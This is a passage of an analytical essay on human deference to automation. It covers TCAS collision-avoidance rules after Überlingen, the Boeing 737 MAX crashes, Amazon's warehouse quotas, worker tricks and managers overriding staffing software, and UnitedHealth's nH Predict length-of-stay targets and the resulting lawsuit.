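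The Boeing's crew had a clear rule never to fly against an advisory, and had practised in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS in a classroom and on a parked aircraft, and according to their airline had never faced a real advisory. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a summary by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, reports that investigators concluded both crews were following procedures as they had learned them. That is a little generous to the Tupolev's crew, whose manual prohibited flying against an advisory, but they had seconds to choose between conflicting instructions.

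### How TCAS works

A transponder is a radio on an aircraft that replies automatically when another radio interrogates it. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. The delay before the reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply itself contains the altitude. TCAS then estimates the time to closest approach:

time = distance / closing speed

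When the advisories sounded over Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.202 nautical miles per second. At that speed they would meet in about 35 seconds, and they collided 36 seconds after the advisories.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when the estimated time to closest approach drops below 48 seconds. This advisory is a flag: the crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but must not manoeuvre because of the flag alone. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft are also likely to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", which is an instruction despite its name. TCAS is designed on the assumption that the pilot will respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, it can call for 2,500 feet per minute.

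When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages, without any input from the pilots, so that one crew gets an upward advisory and the other a downward one. If both computers choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches.

### Why one crew's judgment defeats the pair

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and 35 seconds from meeting. A pilot who obeys the advisory takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, and so climbs or descends about 700 feet within the 35 seconds. A pilot who ignores the advisory might stay level or move vertically in the opposite direction at the same rate.

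| First crew | Second crew | Vertical gap if ignoring means staying level | Vertical gap if ignoring means flying the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Obeys | 1,400 feet | 1,400 feet |
| Obeys | Ignores | 700 feet | 0 |
| Ignores | Obeys | 700 feet | 0 |
| Ignores | Ignores | 0 | 1,400 feet |

If both crews fly opposite to their advisories, they are as safe as if both had obeyed, but neither can know that the other will disobey. If each crew independently flies against its advisory one time in ten, exactly one of them will do so in 18% of encounters (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The aircraft will then both climb or both descend, which would never happen if both crews always obeyed.

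The controller's plan could also have worked. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed safely beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Russian right-of-way rules required a pilot with traffic on the left to descend and one with traffic on the right to climb, which would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up. Any of these plans would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's plan and the Boeing's crew followed the one from TCAS.

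The controller could not see that the plans conflicted. TCAS equipment could in principle send its advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that link, so he depended on a radio report. He repeated his order to the Tupolev seven seconds after the Boeing's crew received their TCAS advisory to descend. The channel was busy, so the crew could not report the advisory until 23 seconds after they received it, and by then he had turned back to the Airbus.

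Other encounters show the same pattern. The *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes an Airbus A321 whose crew descended on a controller's order despite an advisory to climb. The crew of the other aircraft, a Boeing 737, obeyed their advisory to descend, and the two aircraft passed only 100 feet apart vertically. In another case, the crews of an A340 and an A319 both followed their advisories, although their controllers had told them to do the reverse, and the aircraft passed 1,020 feet apart.

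The bulletin also compares two 737s that received climb advisories at their maximum certified altitude. One climbed only 100 feet, which still helped. The pilot of the other decided to descend instead, towards an aircraft that was also descending. EUROCONTROL picked these cases to persuade pilots to comply, so they illustrate the danger well but do not show how common it is.

### The near-collision over Japan and the new rule

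Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in the same way. ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) describes how, on 31 January 2001, a controller ordered a Boeing 747 to descend because it was converging with a DC-10. At the same time, TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10's vapour trail, judged that descending would work, and believed the controller had taken both aircraft into account. Both aircraft descended. The crews swerved at the last moment, and the 747 passed an estimated 130 feet below the DC-10. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived.

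The pilot was wrong to trust the controller's order. EUROCONTROL's 2002 bulletin appears to describe the same encounter. It says the controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but mixed up the call signs. The intended order would have agreed with TCAS.

*Study into near-miss in January 2001 convinces investigators* (Fullbrook, 2002) reports that Japanese investigators called for collision warnings to take precedence over controllers' instructions. The investigators' report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

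ICAO then revised its procedures for pilots, according to its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). The revision, approved to take effect in 2003, made clear that pilots must follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. From 27 November 2003, a new standard also required airlines' operations manuals to cover TCAS procedures and training. Pilots may still refuse if obeying would clearly endanger the aircraft. Having the other aircraft in sight does not justify refusing, because a pilot may misjudge its path or be looking at the wrong one.

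### Better software and imperfect compliance

Later software responds better when a pilot disobeys. The version on the Japanese aircraft could not reverse its advisories in an encounter like theirs, and the version at Überlingen could reverse some but did not that night. EUROCONTROL simulated the collision with a modification that engineers had already developed, and found that TCAS would have reversed the Boeing's advisory from "descend" to "climb". If the Boeing's crew had followed the reversal, the aircraft would have passed safely. Version 7.1 of TCAS, which Europe now requires, can make such reversals.

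Engineers also replaced a confusing instruction, "adjust vertical speed", with "level off" in version 7.1 of TCAS. The old instruction meant that a pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an A319 pilot who responded to it by climbing much faster. Airbus has added one function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps crews follow advisories using the autopilot or display guidance. ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, chooses advisories from precomputed tables based on a probabilistic model of how aircraft move.

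Pilots still often fail to comply fully. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of radar data collected before mid-2020 in the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They applied a strict test, which checked only whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds, and a second test that allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the limits of gentle acceleration.

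| Response after eight seconds | Strict test | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The 34% figure is high mostly because the test is strict. An aircraft climbing fast when TCAS issues a "level off" advisory is still climbing eight seconds later, even if the pilot has begun to respond, and the strict test counts that as flying the opposite way. The finding that pilots often respond too weakly is more reliable. Even with the allowance for reaction time, they fully followed fewer than a third of initial climb and descend advisories and did not respond to nearly a quarter.

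The study did not examine why. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots, found that they did not follow 15% of advisories, most often because they had the other aircraft in sight. False alarms may also contribute. About two-thirds of the advisories in the radar study were to level off. TCAS typically issues these to aircraft that are approaching their assigned altitude quickly and would probably have levelled off anyway.

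In 84% of the encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so there were no coordinated manoeuvres to disrupt. This weakens the case for obedience only partly, because a pilot often cannot tell whether the other crew also has an advisory.

### When a duty to obey is justified

The strongest reason to require pilots to obey TCAS is that it coordinates both aircraft, so each crew can predict what the other will do. An experienced pilot may judge the other aircraft's current path correctly and still make a fatal choice, because TCAS has already instructed the other crew to change it.

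TCAS also has better information than the people involved. According to EUROCONTROL, TCAS updates every second and can use altitude steps of 25 feet, while controllers' radar updated every four to ten seconds and showed altitude in steps of 100 feet. In Zurich, the radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. The Japanese investigators considered it practically impossible for pilots to judge another aircraft's movement by sight at high speed and altitude until it is very close. The students in Skitka's flight experiment could check the computer's prompts against reliable gauges, but a pilot has no gauge that shows what the other crew will do next.

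These advantages are decisive because crews have so little time. Ten seconds spent checking an advisory uses up more than a quarter of the warning. But a short deadline alone does not justify obeying a machine, since soldiers may also have only seconds to act on a computer's output, with less reason to trust it.

The task is also narrow. TCAS chooses a vertical manoeuvre to avoid a collision, and the crew returns to the controller's instructions once the danger has passed. It does not issue climb or descend advisories very close to the ground, and the Tupolev's manual gave priority to ground proximity warnings. Because the task is narrow, the software can be tested on recorded and simulated encounters to find out when it fails. ICAO cites monitoring programmes that found many real events in which TCAS had improved safety. The radar study also found wider gaps between aircraft, on average,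 when pilots followed climb and descend advisories, but it compared only a few close encounters.

A navigation app meets few of these conditions. A driver usually has time to stop and can sometimes see that the road ahead is gone.

A serious objection is that a duty to obey could teach pilots to defer to unreliable automation. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous such automation can be. Its flight control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high, and it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. Five months later, false sensor data triggered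 MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed another 157 people.

Overriding the automation was the right response. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but they could not move the tail by hand at high speed and turned the motor back on.

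MCAS moved the controls itself rather than instructing pilots to act, so the crashes are not evidence that the TCAS rule made crews too deferential. They do show that a duty to obey should cover one thoroughly tested function rather than automation in general. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and the crew did not need to coordinate with another aircraft. The pilots could also feel and see the nose dropping. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and limits how far MCAS can move the tail.

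TCAS can act on false data too. It depends on the altitude the other aircraft reports, and a pilot has little chance of noticing an error in it within 35 seconds. If the rules require pilots to obey anyway, the people who can change the system have to find and correct its faults quickly. They have not always done so. Before the Überlingen collision, engineers had already developed a modification that could have prevented it, but Europe did not require version 7.1, which included the change, on existing airliners until December 2015.

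## Warehouse software that assigns and paces work

A pilot has to obey a collision warning for less than a minute, but a warehouse picker, who collects the goods for each order, follows a computer's instructions all day. The software chooses the next shelf, times the picker and compares the result with a target. Pickers who miss the target can lose their jobs.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for the use of software to assign, pace, rate or discipline workers. They have mostly studied it among ride-hailing drivers, couriers and online freelancers, who get their work from a platform. Warehouse workers also have a manager on the floor, who can read the software's records and sometimes change them.

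### A picker's shift

The picker starts by scanning the barcode on their badge, so the system can attribute every later scan to them. The system then displays the first item on a handheld scanner or announces it by voice. In Danish retail warehouses, for instance, workers hear instructions through a headset or a vest with a speaker. Workers using voice systems usually confirm the shelf by reading out a short code posted there, which leaves both hands free for lifting. A worker with a scanner scans the shelf and the item instead. Each confirmation brings up the next instruction.

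The software also uses the confirmations to time the worker. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes this practice at Amazon. Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers over two years and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. Amazon's software measures the time between scans and calculates each worker's "rate", the number of items per hour. According to the workers' posts, a new picker is expected to manage a little over 200, and the figure rises to 420 in peak season. A picker has 18 seconds to reach, find and scan each item at 200 an hour, and less than nine seconds at 420.

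One worker said that 15-minute breaks are included in the time used to calculate the rate. A picker who must average 200 items an hour over four hours, and takes one such break, has to pick 800 items in three and three-quarter hours, or about 213 an hour.

When a few minutes pass without a scan, the system records "time off task". A manager may then ask what happened and either clear the record or issue a warning. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal. Another said that reaching 99.6% of the target counted as underperformance unless the manager accepted an excuse. With a target of 200 items an hour, that is eight items short of 2,000 over a ten-hour shift.

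The rate is a crude measure of work. A popcorn machine counts for as much as a chocolate bar, and a stopped conveyor belt can make a worker look slow. The system cannot track restocking or training, so workers or managers have to enter those hours by hand.

### Following instructions that workers know are poor

Pickers who follow a bad instruction may not be showing automation bias, because they may see that the route is wasteful. One picker told Cheon and Erickson that those who work as directed keep making the same trips back and forth only because the computer tells them to. They go because they can't scan while they object. Displaying the contrary evidence removed the bias in Skitka's scenarios, but it would not help people who have already seen that evidence.

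Amazon issued 13,000 disciplinary notices in the year to April 2020 at a Staten Island warehouse that employed about 5,300 people, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Amazon issued 13,000 disciplinary notices at single U.S. warehouse*. That is about 2.5 per employee, though people who left during the year would have received some of them. The notices concerned accuracy as well as speed. In a notice for miscounting the contents of a storage bin, Amazon warned one man that it would fire him if he made six such errors in a year. The US Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, investigated Amazon and concluded that its discipline of slow workers created "a culture of fear".

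The threat is weaker when workers are scarce. A former manager quoted by Fortune (2022) recalled managers joking about how little write-ups mattered, because the human resources department would excuse them. It was "almost impossible to get fired". For a while, workers still had targets but could miss them with little consequence.

A worker's freedom also depends on the manager who reviews gaps in the worker's record. One interviewee's record wrongly showed an hour-long break. A good relationship with management was enough to clear it up, but the interviewee thought others might not be so lucky. Cheon and Erickson conclude that workers found their managers less predictable than the software. Human review can correct mistakes, but the worker has to persuade someone who is also responsible for the warehouse's output.

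### Tricks that satisfy the metrics

Amazon workers have found many ways to improve their numbers without working as the software directs. They call these methods tricks, and the tricks differ in who gains and who loses:

- A worker shelving ten copies of a book scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then puts all ten away together. This saves effort and harms nobody if the count is right.
- A picker prints the barcodes for items and shelves, then scans them in one place instead of walking to each location.
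- A picker with a widely spread route logs out for five minutes. The software gives the route to a colleague, and the picker logs back in to get another one.
- A worker who needs a longer break asks a neighbour to scan an item at their station, so that no gap appears.

Logging out is the least defensible of these, because it passes a slow route to someone who will struggle to meet the same target. The book trick is arguably a better procedure than the official one. The software's data doesn't distinguish the two practices, because both make the worker appear faster.

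Cheon and Erickson explain the tricks with an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory and studied the games his colleagues played to beat their production quotas. Burawoy became absorbed in winning, and noticed that by playing he had accepted the rules and was producing more for the company. Similarly, an Amazon picker who finds a clever way to pick 420 items an hour has not challenged that target. If managers take the recorded rates as proof that the target is reasonable, the tricks may make it harder for other workers to object.

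The comparison is imperfect because Burawoy's colleagues earned bonus pay for exceeding their quotas, while the picker who printed barcodes was worried about falling short. Someone who games a metric to keep a job has not consented to it in the same way as someone chasing a bonus.

The study is good evidence of these practices and how they work. It cannot show how common they are, because people who discuss their jobs on forums probably know more tricks than their colleagues. Cheon interviewed no managers. Cheon did most of the observation between 2020 and 2022, so Amazon may have closed some of the loopholes since then.

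### Who lifts the heavy goods

Software that assigns work also determines how hard each person's day will be. A picker who hears one item at a time through a headset cannot easily tell whether colleagues are lifting less.

In *Association of objectively measured lifting load with low-back pain, stress, and fatigue*, Bláfoss, Aagaard and colleagues (2024) followed 85 Danish workers at ten warehouse sites for 21 days. They used the companies' logistics records to measure how much weight each person lifted. The workers rated their back pain from 0 to 10 by text message before and after each shift. The table shows how much worse the pain was on days with heavier loads than on days when workers lifted less than 500 kg, after adjustment for differences such as age, earlier back pain and working conditions.

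| Weight lifted in a day | Workdays recorded | Extra pain after work | Extra pain next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 kg | 439 | – | – |
| 500–1,999 kg | 143 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 2,000–3,499 kg | 118 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 3,500–4,999 kg | 191 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 kg or more | 50 | 1.26 | 0.97 |

Researchers usually treat a one-point difference on this scale as large enough to matter to a patient. On the heaviest days, the difference in pain was more than one point after work and almost one point the next morning. Stress after work was also 0.72 points higher on those days, but the study found no clear link with bodily fatigue. The true effect on pain may be larger, since people with bad backs tend to leave or avoid the heaviest jobs.

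Workers lifted an average of 1,667 kg a day, but some lifted almost nothing and one daily total came close to 10,000 kg. Largely the same people did the heavy lifting day after day, as about 78% of the variation was between workers and 22% was between different days for the same worker.

It is less certain how far the software caused this. *When the manager is an algorithm*, a later conference abstract by Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues (2025), states that management by headset distributes lifting unevenly and raises the risk of back pain for those with the heaviest loads. But the 85 workers had different job titles and handled goods ranging from bread to household equipment, so some of the gap must come from their jobs. The 2024 study also did not compare the software with a supervisor handing out the same orders, who might have been no fairer.

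The Danish group is now designing an alternative called the Ergorithm. It gives each pallet a score from 0 to 1. Heavy goods stored close together score above 0.5, and light goods spread over a longer distance score below it. The software alternates between the two kinds so that each worker's average stays near 0.5. A picker who has just finished a pallet scoring 0.8 might get one scoring 0.2, which involves more walking and less lifting. In preliminary simulations, this evened out the loads without reducing productivity.

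Workers liked the idea but worried about meeting their performance targets. Those targets also shaped their view of what makes a pallet good, so they disagreed with the researchers, who were concerned about workers' backs. If the target counts items per hour, a light pallet that requires a long walk lowers a worker's rate, even if it is easier on the back. Assigning work more fairly therefore requires a target that allows for the walking.

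Broader surveys also link algorithmic management to poorer health. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, which sampled workers across Europe, found a weak but consistent association beyond the effects of well-known work stressors. Monitoring appeared to matter most. Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, found similar links among Swedish logistics workers. According to Karolinska Institutet's *ALGOSH* newsletter, these links were strongest among drivers. The Swedish study measured everything at one point in time, so it cannot rule out that companies use more of this software in jobs that were already harder on people.

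### Managers who switched the software off

Supervisors can lose discretion to software too. In June 2026, Business Insider reported on internal documents about an Amazon system called Full Facility Load Balancing, which recommends moving workers between parts of a warehouse as the flow of packages changes. The system rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to a summary of the report in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon called those figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

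A second Business Insider report, in July, described managers who ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to turn the automation off. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the report in detail. Soon after Amazon first tested a version of the software that enforced its staffing decisions, one warehouse manager asked for it to be shut off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended the enforcement within minutes.

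The managers complained that the software cut staff after a brief dip in packages, pulled people away from urgent work and stopped managers from reassigning idle workers. One blamed it for packages that kept circling the building instead of going through the first time.

Some of the resistance was less principled. Amazon's documents describe sites that kept more staff than they needed and "hid" hours by editing time records. Years earlier, a worker had told Cheon and Erickson that managers hid hours to make their productivity look better.

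Software is better placed than a manager to see that one area of a warehouse is short of people, but the manager may have a better idea of how long the shortage will last. Suppose every package passes through sorting and then packing, and each worker in either area handles 100 packages an hour. With 12 people sorting and 8 packing, the warehouse ships 800 packages an hour. Moving two sorters to packing raises that to 1,000. A sorting manager who refuses to release them protects sorting's numbers but limits what the whole warehouse ships, and may not be able to see the shortage in packing. But if the shortage lasts only ten minutes and the walk takes five minutes each way, the two workers will spend the whole time walking.

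Local knowledge can also turn into prejudice. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), one manager asked whether the system understood that a tall, 250-pound man was much better at a physical task than a 67-year-old woman under five feet tall. That may be true of two particular people, but assigning work on this basis in general could easily become discrimination by age or sex.

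Amazon's planning documents treated the overrides as proof that advice alone does not change managers' behaviour. They said nobody could measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement, and one stated that "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026". The point about measurement is partly right. If managers always keep two extra people, nobody learns whether the area could have coped without them. But Amazon could find out by enforcing the recommendations during randomly chosen hours and comparing the results, while letting managers stop the trial if packages piled up. It would also learn from recording why managers overrode the system. The documents also proposed counting fewer overrides as a success, which would reward the company for silencing good objections as well as bad ones.

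Amazon said the report's premise was wrong. The company described a pilot at a small number of American sites in which managers still make the final staffing decisions, with better information. It said the quoted plans came from an early document and the complaints from a handful of managers in a channel set up to collect feedback.

If that arrangement continues, the software gives managers guidance. Under hard enforcement, it would give them instructions, and managers who still had to answer for late packages would take the blame for a system they could not control, as Elish described.

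Amazon had tried something similar in 2019 at a warehouse known as BFI4. It told managers to rely on AutoFlow, which updated its staffing recommendations every 15 minutes, and to override it only when they saw something go wrong. BloombergQuint reported that AutoFlow at first sent workers to new stations, then back a couple of hours later. The head of the shipping department thought the team would have done better without it. Early failures in the 2026 pilot show that taking away managers' override before the software has improved does harm, but because AutoFlow got better over time, they do not show that the approach cannot work.

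### The employers' case

The best argument for directing pickers by computer is that no one person can see all the orders at once. If ten customers each want something from the same distant aisle, a picker who completes one order at a time walks there ten times. Software can combine the orders into one trip, which saves the worker walking and gets customers their goods sooner.

Software can also prevent mistakes. *Comparative Study of Selected Order-Picking Methods* points out that accuracy with a paper list depends on the worker's care. A scanner can reject the wrong item on the spot, but pressure for speed undermines this check when workers scan one book ten times, or scan printed barcodes away from the shelf, to meet their targets.

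Employers can also argue that a computer has no favourites. Cheon and Erickson's interviews partly support this, since workers complained that some managers used the tracking to give people a hard time. Amazon's system is supposed to share out picking tasks evenly, and workers who log out to get a better route undermine this. But managers still decide which gaps in the record to excuse, so favouritism can affect the decisions that matter most to a worker's job. The Danish lifting records also show that loads can be very unequal even when software assigns work without favouritism.

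The evidence is stronger for using software to plan work than for using it to enforce a pace. AutoFlow's improvement came from changing where people worked, and the savings from combining orders don't depend on disciplining someone who reaches 99.6% of a target. An employer could argue that without any measure of pace, a few people would do less and leave more work for their colleagues. That justifies keeping some record of output, but an average over several weeks would reveal a persistent problem without requiring workers to explain every trip to the toilet.

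### Laws on quotas and data

American states have begun by requiring employers to disclose their targets. New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, signed in December 2022, requires employers to tell warehouse workers their quotas and how they are performing, and protects workers from undisclosed or unlawful quotas, according to The Verge's *New NY state law takes aim at warehouse work quotas* (2022). California fined Amazon $5.9 million over undisclosed quotas that the state said put workers' safety at risk, according to Fortune's *California fines Amazon $5.9 million, saying it worked warehouse employees so hard* (2024).

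Disclosure would spare workers from having to work out for themselves how they are tracked, as some of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees had to do at Amazon. One learned about the tracking when managers mentioned a package count during the first week, and searched Google and online forums for an explanation. A worker who knows the target can at least tell whether a warning is justified.

The California fine shows that the state enforces its rules, but it does not show that the work became slower or safer. To find out, researchers would need to compare targets and injuries before and after the law took effect, and preferably include similar warehouses in states without such a law.

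Italy's data protection authority ordered Amazon to stop collecting certain data, which HumanXAI's *Beyond Efficiency* (2026) cites as an example of European regulators pushing back against the surveillance of warehouse workers. Such an order can protect workers' privacy, but a company could comply and still keep a punishing target, because counting items per hour requires very little data. Separate European rules cover dismissal by software.

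Neither kind of measure gives a single picker much power to refuse. Publishing a target of 420 items an hour does not lower it, and a picker who objects alone still risks a warning. Disclosure is probably most useful to workers who can bargain together, because a union that knows the target can negotiate over it. Cheon and Erickson found little collective action of that kind among the workers they studied, although employees at one New York warehouse voted to join the Amazon Labor Union in April 2022.

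## A health insurer's forecast that became a staff target

At naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, a prediction about patients became a target for staff. Software estimated how many days each patient would spend in a nursing home, and managers compared the actual stays with these estimates when they assessed staff.

The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people in place of traditional Medicare, its own insurance programme. After a serious illness or injury, many patients need weeks of nursing and therapy before they can go home. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of this care in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. A private plan saves money when patients leave the nursing home sooner. That can also be good for patients, since nursing homes have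 long profited from keeping people as long as possible, and most people would rather recover at home.

### How nH Predict produces a discharge date

In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the software, nH Predict, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of six million past patients and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated 17 days.

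That figure describes how long similar patients stayed, which can differ from how long they needed care. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave a nursing home because they can't afford to remain. The database records a short stay for them, just as it does for people who recover quickly. Even a perfect average would be too short for many patients, and a forecast made on arrival cannot account for a later infection or fall. In 2023, naviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

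The case manager gathers the medical records and presses for more time or recommends ending payment. One of naviHealth's physicians makes the final decision. According to Ross and Herman, the company told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the forecast date. The software therefore set the timetable, even though a physician made the decision.

Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and the software predicted a stay of 15 days. Her doctor had told her to keep her weight off the leg for at least six weeks. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying a couple of days after the forecast date, when staff still had to move her with a lifting harness. She stayed for nearly three months, and the bill came to almost $40,000. A judge later ruled that the insurer should pay all of it.

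### The 1% target

In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast days, according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained. In 2023, the company narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to the total across patients, so if the software forecast 100 days for a group of ten, the 2023 target allowed them no more than 101 days in total.

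For the man with the broken shoulder, 1% of 17 days is about four hours. The target did not require him to leave within four hours of his forecast, because another patient's early departure could make up for his extra days. But the allowance for a whole caseload was also small. If each of his case manager's 27 patients had a forecast of 17 days, the total would be 459 days and the allowance about four and a half days.

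One patient could use up the whole allowance. A nursing-home association told the Senate about a patient the software expected to leave after 13.2 days, but who had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. In the caseload of 27, those 16 extra days would exceed the allowance by more than 11 days. The other 26 patients would have to leave an average of ten and a half hours early to make up for it.

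The 2023 target also included "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If naviHealth counted those stays at their actual length, a patient with a 17-day forecast who returned to hospital after three days would have improved the case manager's figures, because the stay was 14 days shorter than forecast.

A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target used company-wide data, that the company did not apply it to any individual patient's care, and that it was one of several performance measures. Supervisors would look into the reasons when a case manager missed it. But one document listed the target among a case manager's goals, and a presentation tracked case managers' monthly results against it. This supports the former employees' account that supervisors held them personally to the target.

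This difference matters because results vary more by chance in small groups, so a target that is reasonable for a company can depend heavily on luck for one employee. Suppose the forecasts are right on average and individual stays differ from them with a standard deviation of ten days. A case manager with 300 patients a year would then exceed the 1% limit by chance about 38% of the time. Across 100,000 patients, that would almost never happen.

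The evidence that staff were disciplined for missing the target is weaker than the evidence that the target existed. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including one for length of stay, but also for late paperwork. Two other former case managers, who spoke anonymously, described similar pressure. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It has consistently said that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria.

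### How a target removes discretion

A forecast works much like an instruction once an employer scores staff on how closely they follow it. NarxCare's drug-risk scores have a similar effect on physicians. Like the warehouse pickers, the former employees said they had followed outputs they thought were wrong. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who could not yet climb his stairs after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Lynch and her colleagues said the company refused most of the extensions they requested, and that case managers sometimes did not dare to request one.

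The physicians could still approve a longer stay, but they depended on records and recommendations from staff who had a reason not to press for one. After staff complained about one physician who kept rejecting their advice, a supervisor told them that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it trains physicians to read all the documents. Every step of the process involved a person, but if the former employees are right, the people who knew the patient best were penalized for disagreeing with the forecast, and the physician who could overrule it might not have known there was a reason to.

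A target can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose three similar patients need 10, 17 and 24 days, an average of 17. If the insurer stops paying at 17 days and the third patient leaves, the stays become 10, 17 and 17. All three patients appear to have recovered on time or early. If those stays then enter the database, the next forecast will be 14.7 days, and a patient who needs 17 will seem to be recovering slowly.

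Several former employees thought the software itself was useful, and one supported it because it helped people get home sooner. In a 2022 paper, managers at UnitedHealth's Optum division reported that naviHealth saved more than 20% per episode of care. Some of the care it cut was probably unnecessary, but to know how much, an insurer would also have to check how many patients fell, returned to hospital or lost the ability to live at home. The insurer could keep most of the benefit by using the forecast date as a prompt to re-examine the patient, without scoring staff on whether they meet it.

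### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His estate sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients and families joined the case.

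Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment, held stays to within 1% of the forecast, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. It cites STAT for the target and the discipline, so it adds no independent evidence on those points. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the whole paragraph containing these claims. Because the company's spokesperson had discussed the 1% target in 2023, it is unclear which parts the company disputes.

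In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, several of them because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing, UnitedHealth says the evidence will establish that physicians made the decisions. The plaintiffs say the company did not let its nurses and physicians depart from the software.

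A physician's name on every denial might be enough for UnitedHealth if the court reads the promise as requiring only nominal control. The plaintiffs have a stronger case if the promise requires clinicians to make the decisions themselves, but they would need evidence of how the company treated staff who disagreed.

They may get some. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to hand over several kinds of documents:

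- its policies for nursing-home claims since 2017, two years before it began using nH Predict
- records of the software's purpose, including whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors
- its internal AI board's reviews of the tool, and the savings it expected from buying naviHealth.

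UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. The court accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, so it excluded policies for those hospitals. It also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and the software. The increase is a good reason to look at the records, but naviHealth brought new managers and procedures as well as a forecast, so we can't tell from the timing which of them raised the rate.

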